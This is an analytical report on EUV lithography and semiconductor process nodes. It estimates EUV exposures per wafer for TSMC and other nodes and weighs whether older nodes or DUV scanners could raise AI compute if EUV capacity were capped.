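# Node choice and AI compute per EUV exposure

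## EUV lithography, process nodes and the exposure budget

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints chip patterns onto silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, close to that of X-rays. Chipmakers use it for the finest parts of their most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, and it produces only a few dozen a year.

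Each new generation of manufacturing process fits more computing power onto a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips. It also tends to require more EUV exposures, or passes through an EUV scanner, per wafer. A chipmaker limited to a fixed number of exposures might therefore get more AI compute from an older process than from the newest one. This matters to AI policy because some proposals for slowing AI would limit the number or use of EUV scanners, and chipmakers could reduce the effect of such a limit by switching processes. Whether switching would help depends on the computing power of a finished wafer from each process and the number of EUV exposures needed to make it.

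### How a wafer gets its layers

A factory makes all the chips on a wafer together, one patterned layer on top of another. To make a layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A scanner then projects a pattern onto the wafer from a mask, which acts as a stencil. Other machines etch or deposit material where the pattern allows, and clean the wafer for the next round. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, counts about 70 masks for a wafer on a leading 3nm process, of which about 20 are for EUV. ASML gives a figure of 100 or more rounds of printing, but that is for chips in general, so Patel's count is the better guide to 3nm.

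The other 50 or so masks go into deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. The most capable of these are DUV immersion scanners, which send 193-nanometre light through a film of water. How fine a pattern either kind of machine can print in one exposure follows from a standard formula in optics:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ is a process quality factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives an aperture of 1.35 for a DUV immersion scanner and 0.33 for a standard EUV scanner. With an aperture of 1.35 and k₁ at 0.25, the formula gives a theoretical minimum half-pitch of about 36 nanometres for a single DUV immersion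 exposure. ASML gives 13 nanometres as the working resolution of its 0.33-aperture EUV machines.

Only some of a chip's layers need EUV's fine resolution, mainly the lowest ones, which hold the transistors and the first levels of wiring between them. The wires higher up are wider and further apart, so a DUV scanner can print them in a single exposure. Tom's Hardware lists 295 wafers an hour for one current immersion DUV model, compared with 160 to 220 for recent EUV models.

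Chipmakers can also print a dense layer with coarser DUV light by multipatterning, which builds the layer from several exposures, or from one exposure plus deposition and etching steps that multiply the lines. At 7nm, one EUV exposure can replace three or four older patterning cycles, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*, and Tom's Hardware gives a total of up to 34 patterning steps with DUV against nine with EUV. If a layer is too fine for one EUV exposure, chipmakers can multipattern it with two or more.

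### What happens in one exposure

Inside an EUV scanner, a laser hits each droplet of tin three times. The first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the last makes it give off 13.5-nanometre light. Glass absorbs light of this wavelength, so the scanner steers it with mirrors, and the mask is also a patterned mirror. The pattern on the mask is four times its final size, and the optics shrink it as they project it onto the wafer.

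The scanner exposes a wafer one field at a time. Each field measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres, according to ASML's product page for the *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, which chipmakers use at 5nm and 3nm. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while the light sweeps a field, and then the wafer shifts sideways for the next sweep. At 160 wafers an hour, the NXE:3600D spends 22.5 seconds on each wafer. ASML specified the speed of an earlier model on the basis of 96 fields per wafer. If the same number applies to the NXE:3600D, each field takes less than a quarter of a second. The scanner keeps up that pace partly by measuring the next wafer while it exposes the current one.

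All 96 sweeps together count as one EUV exposure, or wafer pass, meaning one trip of one wafer through the scanner with one mask. A wafer with 20 single-patterned EUV layers uses 20 exposures whether the factory cuts it into sixty large AI processors or several hundred phone chips, so it makes sense to count exposures per wafer first and then divide by the useful output.

### Node names and the chips that go with them

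The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node and names it with a length in nanometres that no longer matches any particular dimension on the chip. ASML sells EUV scanners with the same 13-nanometre resolution for the 7nm, 5nm, 3nm and 2nm nodes, so the labels cannot be the widths of printed lines. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI processors, calls these nodes N7, N5, N3 and N2, and sells variants of each. The "5nm class" includes N5, N4 and N4P, as well as 4N and 4NP, two versions for the chip designer Nvidia.

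Nvidia's A100 is an N7 chip. Its successors, the H100 and the B200, both belong to the 5nm class, so the B200's gains over the H100 come mostly from design, packaging and the choice of number format rather than a finer process. Nvidia moved to N3 for Rubin, its 2026 generation. AMD's MI455X uses N2 for its compute dies. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and a large processor may join several.

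TSMC made the original version of N7 entirely with DUV scanners and introduced EUV only in a later variant, so an A100 wafer uses no EUV exposures. The nodes after N7 all need EUV exposures, in growing numbers.

### Why exposures may run short

The exposure budget is the total number of EUV exposures available in a year. If no rule limits it, it equals the number of scanners times the wafers each can process per hour times the hours each runs. Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, assumes 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, which gives about 590,000 exposures per scanner per year. He estimates that 250 to 300 scanners are already in factories, which would give the industry roughly 150 to 180 million exposures a year.

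He calculates that filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3nm logic, which need 1.1 million exposures at 20 per wafer. A further 6,000 wafers on 5nm and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to roughly 2 million exposures, about as many as three and a half scanners can make in a year. On these figures, processor wafers on the newest node account for only a little over half of the EUV exposures needed for an AI data centre. Moving processors to an older node would not reduce the exposures needed for memory.

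Patel's 75 wafers an hour is less than half the NXE:3600D's official rating of 160. Its successor, the NXE:3800E, can process more than 220, according to van Gerven in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. Those ratings assume a fairly modest dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and layers that need a higher dose take longer. Patel also says he leaves out improvements in scanner speed for simplicity. At 160 wafers an hour and the same uptime, one scanner would deliver about 1.26 million exposures a year, more than double his figure. The size of the budget is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or perhaps three. The comparison between nodes does not depend on the budget's size, as long as an exposure takes about as much scanner time on one node as on another.

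ASML is increasing its output quickly. Tom's Hardware counted 48 EUV systems shipped in 2025 and 16 in the first quarter of 2026. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 "low-NA" scanners, which have an aperture of 0.33. It planned to add 30% for 2027, which would make about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would make about 110. (ASML also sells newer "high-NA" scanners, with an aperture of 0.55 and a resolution of 8 nanometres, but TSMC has said it will not use them for A16 or A14, the nodes that follow N2.) A few months before the July announcement, Patel expected ASML to reach only a little over 100 scanners a year by the end of the decade, even with aggressive expansion. If ASML carries out its plans, it will pass that mark around two years early.

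In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the supply currently planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet customers' demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030, and the company was looking for ways to expand capacity beyond the increase it had announced for 2028.

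A chipmaker needs factory buildings, other equipment and trained staff as well as scanners, and any of these can run out first, so a shortage of scanners is not quite the same as a shortage of exposures. In April, Fouquet had promised investors that ASML would avoid becoming the bottleneck "by all possible means", and van Gerven (2026), in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, quoted a Broadcom executive who placed the bottleneck at TSMC. Patel thinks the limit shifts over time, with scanners becoming the tightest constraint in 2028 or 2029. The October statement makes that more plausible, but for 2026 it seems safer to say that EUV is one of several scarce inputs. A tool cap, meaning a rule that limits the number or use of EUV scanners, could make exposures the binding limit sooner.

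### Compute per EUV exposure and the break-even rule

Suppose that exposures are the binding limit. The quantity for a chipmaker to maximise is then compute per EUV exposure:

compute per EUV exposure = (good dies per wafer × FLOP/s per die) ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

"Good" dies are those without a fatal defect, so the top line already includes yield, the share of dies that are good. FLOP/s are arithmetic operations per second. Manufacturers sometimes count operations that the chip skips because they involve zeros, so a fair comparison has to use dense FLOP/s, which exclude them. Both sides also have to use the same number format, since a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers.

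The reason for using this ratio is easy to see. Call the exposure budget B, the exposures per wafer E and the compute per wafer W, where W is good dies times FLOP/s per die. The budget pays for B ÷ E wafers, and those wafers carry B × W ÷ E of compute in total. B is the same whichever node the chipmaker picks, so the node with the higher W ÷ E produces more compute. The newer node wins when

W(new) ÷ E(new) > W(old) ÷ E(old)

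which, rearranged, is

W(new) ÷ W(old) > E(new) ÷ E(old)

A newer node gets more compute from scarce EUV exposures only if it increases compute per wafer by a larger factor than it increases exposures per wafer. For example, a node that doubles exposures per wafer must more than double compute per wafer.

Take two imaginary nodes, with round numbers that describe no real process. One petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second.

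| | Older node | Newer node |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer | 60 | 50 |
| PetaFLOP/s per die | 1 | 1.8 |
| PetaFLOP/s per wafer | 60 | 90 |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 10 | 20 |
| PetaFLOP/s per exposure | 6 | 4.5 |
| Wafers from 1 million exposures | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Total petaFLOP/s from 1 million exposures | 6 million | 4.5 million |

The newer chip is 80% faster, and the newer wafer carries 50% more compute even though fewer of its dies work. But each newer wafer needs twice as many exposures, so a million exposures produce a third more compute on the older node. To break even, the newer node would need 120 petaFLOP/s per wafer, or 2.4 petaFLOP/s per die at the same yield. At 3 petaFLOP/s per die, it would produce 7.5 petaFLOP/s per exposure, more than the older node.

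The ratio of AI compute to EUV exposures has no finite value for a process that uses no EUV, such as the original N7, because the denominator is zero. An EUV budget does not limit such a process, and other scarce inputs determine its output.

The same caution applies to every other node. In the table, the older node delivers more compute, but it needs 100,000 wafers instead of 50,000, and the customer has to house and power 6 million chips instead of 2.5 million. If the factory could process only 50,000 wafers of either kind, the older node would use half the available exposures and deliver 3 million petaFLOP/s, against 4.5 million from the newer one. The break-even rule therefore holds only when exposures are the first resource to run out.

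## Three views of what chipmakers would do under an EUV limit

Analysts disagree about whether EUV exposures will be the first resource to run out, and about what chipmakers could do if they did. In the "ceiling view", the supply of EUV scanners sets a ceiling on AI compute that older nodes would barely raise. In the "reserve view", older nodes are a large reserve that chipmakers have had little reason to use for AI. In the "DUV view", EUV is the wrong thing to count because DUV scanners can already make useful AI chips.

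The arguments come from forecasts of chip supply and from writing about US export controls on China. None of these sources discusses a tool cap, so their evidence does not always carry over to a limit that applies to every chipmaker.

### The ceiling view: EUV supply limits AI compute

Dylan Patel made the case for a ceiling in March 2026, starting with lead times. The earlier bottlenecks in AI were advanced packaging (joining processors and memory into one unit), power and data centres. Patel thinks companies can relieve those fairly quickly, and notes that Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, and its tools also have long lead times. AI chips had also been taking over production capacity that used to serve phones and PCs. By March, Nvidia was the largest customer of both TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, so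 Patel saw little capacity left to take over. Further growth would have to come from new tools, above all EUV scanners.

Patel then estimated the ceiling. He started with the 250 to 300 EUV scanners already in factories and added 70 for 2026, 80 for 2027 and a number rising to 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700 at the end of the decade. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, they could supply chips for about 200 gigawatts of new data centres a year if every scanner worked only for AI, which Patel does not expect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants a gigawatt a week in 2030, which alone would take about a quarter of that total.

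Buyers could afford to pay ASML much more for scanners, since the three and a half needed for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. Patel argues that higher prices still would not quickly produce more scanners, because the supply chain includes thousands of specialised firms, such as the optics maker Zeiss, and most had not planned for anything like this demand. ASML has since given a different explanation. In October Fouquet told investors that the company's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). ASML is expanding its own site in Eindhoven, but the first phase will not open until 2029. Patel seems to have been right that scanners would fall short of demand, though the cause may not be the one he gave.

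ASML's newer production plans raise Patel's ceiling only a little. If ASML meets them and then keeps making 110 scanners a year through 2030, the total would be 730 to 780 scanners, enough for about 210 to 220 gigawatts a year. The dozen extra machines ASML is considering for 2028 would add little. Scanner speed matters far more. At 160 wafers an hour instead of Patel's 75, each gigawatt requires only about 1.6 scanners, and his 700 scanners could supply around 440 gigawatts. ASML plans to upgrade machines already in factories and introduce faster ones, so 200 gigawatts looks low if all EUV capacity goes to AI.

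AI will probably get far less than 200 gigawatts. *The Binding Constraint* (2026), a forecast by the energy-data company Enverus, also treats EUV scanners as the long-term limit, but its base case for 2030 is only 25 gigawatts of AI chips, with a range of 18 to 35. Part of the gap comes from AI's share of the scanners. Enverus estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of all EUV wafer passes in 2025 and expects about 30% by 2030, because other customers have claimed most of the existing capacity. But 30% of Patel's 200 gigawatts is 60, more than twice the Enverus base case, so the two forecasts must also differ on the number of scanners, their speed or the exposures needed for each gigawatt.

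TSMC, which buys more EUV machines than most chipmakers, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, as KSL also reported. That could change by 2028, or under a tool cap.

### The reserve view: older nodes could add a lot of compute

Patel's 200-gigawatt figure includes only chips made with EUV. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the industry could not go back to 7nm and print the chips with DUV, as Chinese firms do. He pointed out that people had predicted hard limits on AI before. When the electricity grid could not supply new data centres fast enough, for example, their builders installed gas turbines on site.

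Dwarkesh Patel based his main argument on a comparison of two Nvidia chips. The A100, made on 7nm, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The B100, a 5nm-class sibling of the B200, performs a little over 1,000 trillion by his figure. Some of that roughly threefold gain over several years came from better chip design, which Nvidia could apply to a new 7nm chip. He therefore guessed that a 7nm wafer might deliver about half the output of a newer one. He said he did not have the numbers to hand, but supposed that the world has about as much 7nm capacity as 3nm capacity, perhaps 150,000 wafers a month. Using that 7nm capacity for AI might then add "another fifty or hundred gigawatts".

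The last step does not follow from the others. At Dylan Patel's rate of 55,000 3nm wafers per gigawatt, 150,000 wafers a month would fill about 33 gigawatts a year. With half the output per wafer, 150,000 7nm wafers a month would supply about 16 gigawatts' worth of Rubin-class compute. To reach 50 gigawatts, the industry would need nearly 460,000 7nm wafers a month, about three times as many. Sixteen gigawatts would still be a large reserve if AI ends up with the 25 gigawatts that Enverus expects, but a modest one if it ends up with 200.

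Dylan Patel first objected to the choice of number format. Nvidia built the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic, but it designed later chips mainly for 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, which AI models increasingly use. A comparison at 16 bits therefore leaves out much of what the newer chips were designed to do. He also put Rubin, the 3nm chip, at around 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, some 16 times the A100. Comparing the A100 with the B100 captures only the gain from 7nm to the 5nm class, but the ceiling in his projection depends on 3nm chips. However, both multiples compare whole processors, and Nvidia's newer ones join two large dies while the A100 has one, so the gain for a given area of wafer is smaller than either multiple suggests.

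His second objection was that large models run across many chips. Data moves much faster inside a chip than between chips, so spreading the same work over more, weaker chips loses performance that a count of operations does not capture. As evidence, he cited a roughly twentyfold difference between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations (the H100 and B200) in serving certain models. But both generations belong to the same process class, as he acknowledged, so the example also shows how much engineers can gain without a newer node. He thinks they could apply some of those gains to 7nm chips, but not others.

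Dwarkesh Patel then asked whether a chipmaker could join several older dies into one large package. Dylan Patel replied that it could, and that Huawei already joins two in one of its Ascend AI processors, but that any such technique that works at 7nm would probably also work at 3nm. This is a good reason to prefer 3nm when both are available. It matters less when the EUV budget is already spent, because 7nm wafers made without EUV would add to the 3nm wafers that the budget allows. The extra chips would still compete with the others for memory, packaging and power.

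The best published support for the reserve view is *Defying Moore*, an article on chip design in *Communications of the ACM*. It uses a performance model to estimate that moving from 7nm to 3nm speeds up large language models by only 1.45 times when die size and memory bandwidth stay the same. If that estimate is right, Dwarkesh Patel's 50% loss was, if anything, too pessimistic.

Dylan Patel thought the idea unlikely on the whole but did not rule it out. He said the industry might go "crazy enough" to do it if compute became valuable enough to justify the higher cost and power use of older chips. Earlier in the conversation, he described something similar in the rental market. He estimated that running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years. Some AI companies had recently agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two to three years, even though newer Blackwell chips were already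 on sale. When buyers cannot get enough of the newest chips, the price of an older one depends on the work it can do. The same reasoning would apply to new chips made on an old process, if someone had the factory lines and a suitable design ready.

### The DUV view: EUV is the wrong thing to count

Chinese chipmakers have had to work without EUV scanners since 2019, when the Dutch government began blocking exports of them to China. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes China's easy access to older DUV immersion scanners as "the real threat", more pressing than its reported EUV prototype. CNAS argues that computing power depends on the number of chips as well as their quality, so a country with enough electricity can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It says China is building new energy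 sources ten times faster than the United States.

*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that the DUV immersion scanners ASML shipped to China in 2024 could support several million 7nm-class wafers a year. ASML shipped 129 of these machines that year, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its sales of them, so they probably received about 90. Each machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million passes a year if run nonstop. A 7nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and without EUV the factory has to double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones.

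Multiplying out the figures gives a slightly lower result. Ninety machines at 2.4 million passes each would make about 216 million passes, more than half of what all the world's EUV scanners could do running nonstop at 160 wafers an hour. If each wafer needs 92 to 116 passes, that is enough passes for about 2 million wafers. To reach "several million", the factory would have to print the easier layers on simpler DUV machines. Both wafer totals also assume that the scanners never stop and make only 7nm chips.

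Even so, the capacity is far more than Huawei's plans require. Its target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. Suppose a wafer holds 60 dies and only 20% work, the lowest yield that Fedasiuk and Torres give for the more difficult 5nm process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Huawei would then need about 133,000 wafers, less than a tenth of what the scanners bought in one year could theoretically print.

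China makes few AI chips, even if DUV capacity is plentiful. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves put its output at 1% to 2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. The research group Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, Huawei's main constraint. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then the constraint starts to shift towards the performance of each chip, as Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times while Huawei remains on 5nm- to 7nm-class processes.

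These figures are evidence against the idea that DUV scanners alone could keep AI compute growing, but they are a weaker guide to what would happen under a worldwide EUV limit. Huawei's memory shortage comes largely from export controls, whereas TSMC's customers can buy HBM from the leading suppliers. TSMC's EUV-free 7nm process presumably also has better yields than SMIC's. A DUV-based AI chip from Taiwan could therefore be much better than China's record suggests, as long as the limit left enough EUV exposures to make the memory.

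DUV scanners are also becoming more plentiful. ASML expects to have capacity for about 130 immersion machines in 2026, twice its EUV capacity. If it expanded at the pace it plans for EUV, that would rise to about 220 in 2028. China is trying to build its own, and Patel guesses it could make around 100 DUV scanners a year by 2030, though he calls this "a shot in the dark". On the DUV view, a cap that covers only EUV scanners leaves most of the world's advanced lithography machines unrestricted. Both think tanks want to restrict DUV scanners too, and to stop ASML from servicing those already in China. The machines need maintenance about every six months, and CNAS expects the Chinese fleet would degrade significantly within a year without it.

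### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement stems from facts that the three groups either assume or leave out, including the number of EUV exposures at each node. Both Patels compared the newest chips with 7nm and passed over the 5nm class as a way to save exposures. If a 5nm wafer needs nearly as many exposures as a 3nm wafer, a chipmaker gains little by moving back one generation, and only the old DUV-based 7nm process saves a substantial number. If a 5nm wafer needs half as many, the 5nm class may be the larger reserve.

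How much compute a wafer gains from a newer node is even less certain. The figures above range from 1.45 times, for 7nm to 3nm with the design held constant, to 16 times, for A100 to Rubin with everything changed. The ceiling view holds only if the gain is towards the upper end of that range. With a gain near 1.45 times, 7nm wafers would be worth having in almost any shortage.

A chipmaker could also use DUV substitution on processes newer than 7nm, moving only some of the EUV layers to DUV multipatterning. It would then get more wafers from the same number of EUV exposures without going back a whole generation. Whether this is practical depends on how many layers it could move and how many good chips it would lose by doing so.

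Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that developers who cannot get Western chips can train models on less capable Chinese ones at some extra cost. Running models for users may be harder on older hardware. According to a data insight listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026), the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Newer chips evidently improve memory and communication in ways that FLOP/s don't measure, so a comparison based on FLOP/s alone will make older nodes look better than they are.

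The views also differ, mostly implicitly, on how fast production could shift. The reserve view assumes that 7nm lines exist and that their owners would turn them over to AI. Nvidia or a competitor would still need a modern chip design for those lines, and *Defying Moore* says it typically takes about 18 months to get from writing a chip's logic to a working chip. If there were too few existing lines, building new factories would take the two to three years that Patel gives. Chipmakers have time for both the design and the factories before an EUV shortage they can see coming in 2028, but they would not if a tool cap took effect within months.

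## How many EUV exposures each node needs

A wafer on TSMC's N5 process needs up to 14 EUV exposures. A wafer on N3E, the version of 3nm that most of TSMC's customers chose, needs about 19. Moving from 3nm back to the 5nm class therefore cuts the exposures per wafer by roughly a quarter, which is useful but well short of the half that would make the 5nm class an obvious fallback. A million exposures would be enough for about 71,000 wafers on N5 or 53,000 on N3E.

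### Where the counts come from

TSMC seldom publishes these numbers. Most come from ASML or analysts, and many articles draw on the same few sources. Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* gives up to four EUV layers for N7+ (the 7nm variant in which TSMC introduced EUV), up to 14 for N5 and over 20 for N3. The N3 figure comes from Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who told investors that N5 was at "over 10 layers" and N3 would be over 20. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* gives the same three numbers but also relies on Wennink for N3, so the agreement adds little evidence.

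"Up to 14" is a maximum, so some N5 chips may use fewer. SemiWiki (2022), summarising an ASML presentation, put typical 5nm processes at 10 or more EUV layers and 3nm at about 20. *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* (2024), from the investor newsletter Silicon Matter, lists unsourced counts for every TSMC node, including 14 to 15 for N5 and 14 to 16 for N4. But Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, say that N4 uses fewer masks than N5. They don't say whether the masks removed were EUV masks. Since N4 and N4P are refinements of N5, 14, give or take one or two, seems a reasonable figure for the whole 5nm class, including the H100 and B200.

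For 3nm, Patel and Ahmad put the original process, N3B, at about 25 exposures and N3E at 19. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives the same two numbers as estimates.

ASML's investor presentation *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (Harchandani, 2024) gives an average of 19 to 21 EUV exposures per wafer for advanced logic in 2025. It elsewhere defines advanced logic as 7nm and finer, but an average over all those wafers could hardly reach 19, because 7nm wafers have few or no EUV exposures and 5nm wafers have 14. The figure probably describes the newest processes in volume production that year, which were mostly 3nm. It fits the analysts' estimate for N3E, and ASML is well placed to know how its customers use its scanners.

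Samsung's numbers come from a single press report, TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024), which cites the Korean outlet TheElec. According to the report, Samsung uses 20 EUV layers at 3nm and plans to use somewhere in the high 20s at 2nm and over 30 at 1.4nm.

Most of these sources speak of layers, but the table below counts exposures, so a double-patterned layer counts twice.

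| Process | EUV exposures per wafer | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 (original) | 0 | DUV-only process | High |
| N7+ | Up to 4 | Tom's Hardware, van Gerven | Good; Silicon Matter has 4 to 5 |
| N6 | Up to 5 | Silicon Matter | Low; one newsletter |
| N5 | Up to 14 | Tom's Hardware, van Gerven | Good; other figures run from "10+" to 15 |
| N4, N4P | About 14 | Inferred from N5 | Fair |
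| N3B | About 25 | WikiChip Fuse, Patel and Ahmad | Fair; analysts' estimates |
| N3E | About 19, perhaps up to 22 | WikiChip Fuse, Patel and Ahmad | Fair to good; ASML's 2025 average is close |
| N3P | About the same as N3E | Inferred from N3E | Fair |
| N2 | 20 or more | Silicon Matter | Low; no upper limit given |
| A16 | Unknown | None | None |
| Samsung 3nm | About 20 | TrendForce | Fair; one press report |
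| Samsung 2nm | High 20s | TrendForce | Fair; reported before production |
| Intel 18A | Unknown | Intel gives savings but no total | None |

### How TSMC cut exposures from N3B to N3E

N3B entered production at the end of 2022 and N3E about a year later. Despite their similar names, the two nodes have different design rules, so a company that has designed circuits for N3B has to redo them for N3E.

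On N3B, TSMC packed some features too tightly for a single EUV exposure and had to double-pattern them. Patel and Ahmad list six affected layers: the contacts, which join the transistors to the wiring; the three lowest wiring layers, M0, M1 and M2; and V1 and V2, which hold the vertical connections, or vias, between wiring layers. For N3E, TSMC moved the features slightly further apart and went back to one exposure for each of these layers, which reduced the total from 25 exposures to 19.

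TSMC's account differs slightly. In 2022 it said at IEDM, a leading conference on chip technology, that "three critical layers" had gone from double to single patterning. Read literally, that would save three exposures and leave 22. WikiChip Fuse takes each of the three to mean a layer of lines together with its vias (vertical connections), which makes six. This fits Patel and Ahmad's list, which has three wiring layers and three via layers, but it is still an interpretation. If it is right, both processes have 19 EUV layers, and N3B prints 13 of them once and six twice. Its "25 layers" would then be 25 exposures.

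Another reason to treat 19 as the low end of a range is that N3E's tightest wiring may need an extra exposure. WikiChip Fuse lists the pitch of that wiring (the distance from one line to the next) as 23 nanometres. ASML's working resolution of 13 nanometres corresponds to a pitch of 26 nanometres, and SemiWiki reported in 2022 that single exposures even at a pitch of 28 were still at the research stage. The optical formula gives a theoretical limit of about 20, so TSMC may have managed 23 in one exposure. Alternatively, it may have multiplied the lines on that layer by deposition and etching, which could require an extra exposure to cut them.

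By the analysts' counts, N3E needs 24% fewer EUV exposures than N3B, and TSMC gave up little density in return. *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* (Shilov, 2023) reports that TSMC advertised 1.7 times the logic density of N5 for N3B and 1.6 times for N3E, a loss of about 6%. The memory cells built into the chip (SRAM) were 5% smaller on N3B than on N5, but returned to their N5 size on N3E.

Customers had other reasons to prefer N3E. Patel and Ahmad say that N3B missed TSMC's targets for performance, power and yield, and its wafers cost more. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC vice president, told Shilov's outlet that N3E would have better yield and a simpler process. Shilov (2024, *TSMC*) reported that by the following year N3E's defect density matched that of N5 at the same age. Apple was the only major customer for N3B. TSMC expected most new 3nm designs to use N3P, a version of N3E shrunk by 2% by adjusting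 the scanners' optics. N3P keeps N3E's design rules, so it probably needs the same number of exposures.

For AI processors, 19 EUV exposures per wafer is a better figure for 3nm than the often-quoted 25. Choosing N3E over N3B saves about six exposures, slightly more than going back from N3E to N5. A chipmaker short of EUV could save as many exposures by relaxing the tightest layers of a new process as by returning to the previous one, if it had time to develop the relaxed version and customers had time to design for it.

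### Why N2 may not need many more

WikiChip Fuse expected TSMC to carry the lessons of N3E over to N2 and to increase its use of EUV only modestly. TSMC disclosed one such change at IEDM in December 2024. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) describes it as making the first metal layer, M1, with one EUV exposure and one etch. (M1 is actually the second-lowest wiring layer, since the numbering starts at M0.)

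A dense wiring layer often takes several rounds of printing and etching. One exposure may define the lines, another may cut them into separate wires, and a third may add the wider shapes. On N2, TSMC prints the finished pattern of the M1 wiring layer in one exposure. The company said this saved "multiple EUV masks" and cut capacitance by nearly 10% in standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build logic. Lower capacitance reduces the energy the circuits use each time they switch. TSMC did not explain how it did this, and Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory, CFET*, call the details a mystery.

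"Multiple" means at least two fewer exposures per wafer, but TSMC did not say what it was comparing against. If N3E already prints M1 in one exposure, as the analysts believe, the comparison must be with a more conventional way of making N2. The disclosure therefore helps explain how N2 could stay near 20 exposures, but doesn't show that N2 needs fewer than N3E. Samsung's plan for 2nm suggests that a process of this generation can need considerably more, so anything from 20 to the high 20s seems possible for N2.

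Intel's 18A, which competes with N2, has its power wires on the back of the wafer, leaving more room on the front for signal wires. Intel (2026) says that wider spacing and single-exposure printing remove as many as 44% of the masks and 42% of the process steps at two of the lowest signal layers. Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* (2026) gives the wider pitch as 32 nanometres, which one EUV exposure can comfortably print. KitGuru applies the 44% to all five layers from M0 to M4, but Intel's document does not support that. The extra wiring on the back uses coarse, mature layers, so it probably adds few or no EUV exposures. TSMC's A16 also delivers power from the back and could benefit in the same way.

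### Fewer exposures on the same node

Chipmakers can also reduce the number of exposures by using pattern-shaping tools, such as Applied Materials' Sculpta and Tokyo Electron's Acrevia. In a dense wiring layer, the gap between the end of one wire and the start of the next is one of the hardest features to print. If the scanner cannot print a small enough gap, the chipmaker can print long lines and divide them with a second exposure, using a cut mask. A pattern-shaping tool can make that second exposure unnecessary. The scanner prints the wire trenches with gaps that are too wide, and the tool then lengthens each trench by etching mostly in one direction until the gaps are the right size.

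Patel and Koch (2025) say in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* that chipmakers' interest in these etching tools is growing. The Belgian research centre imec reports in *High NA EUV lithography* that it has used directional etching to help make 13-nanometre gaps with a single high-NA exposure. This saves at most one or two exposures for each layer that would otherwise need cut masks, and the total saving for a production wafer is unclear. A cap on EUV scanners would not restrict these tools, because they are etchers.

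High-NA scanners can reduce the number of exposures further. Patel and Koch describe an Intel test in which one high-NA exposure replaced three low-NA exposures and more than 40 process steps on a metal layer. Imec finds that one high-NA exposure can replace three or four low-NA masks on the critical wiring layers of the two generations after 2nm.

Until recently, chipmakers used high-NA EUV scanners only for research and development. In July 2026, ASML announced that Intel was using them on selected 18A layers for some of its laptop processors (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). Intel has qualified those layers on both high-NA and low-NA scanners, with matching yields, so it can shift work from its low-NA machines without changing the node. The head of its foundry business said this was already increasing output. TSMC (2026) plans to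 use high-NA scanners in volume production from 2030.

A high-NA EUV scanner can expose a field of only 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the usual size, so a large AI processor that fills a normal field has to be printed in two halves and stitched together. TSMC and ASML are working on larger masks that would remove the need for stitching, but they do not expect the masks to be in production before 2033.

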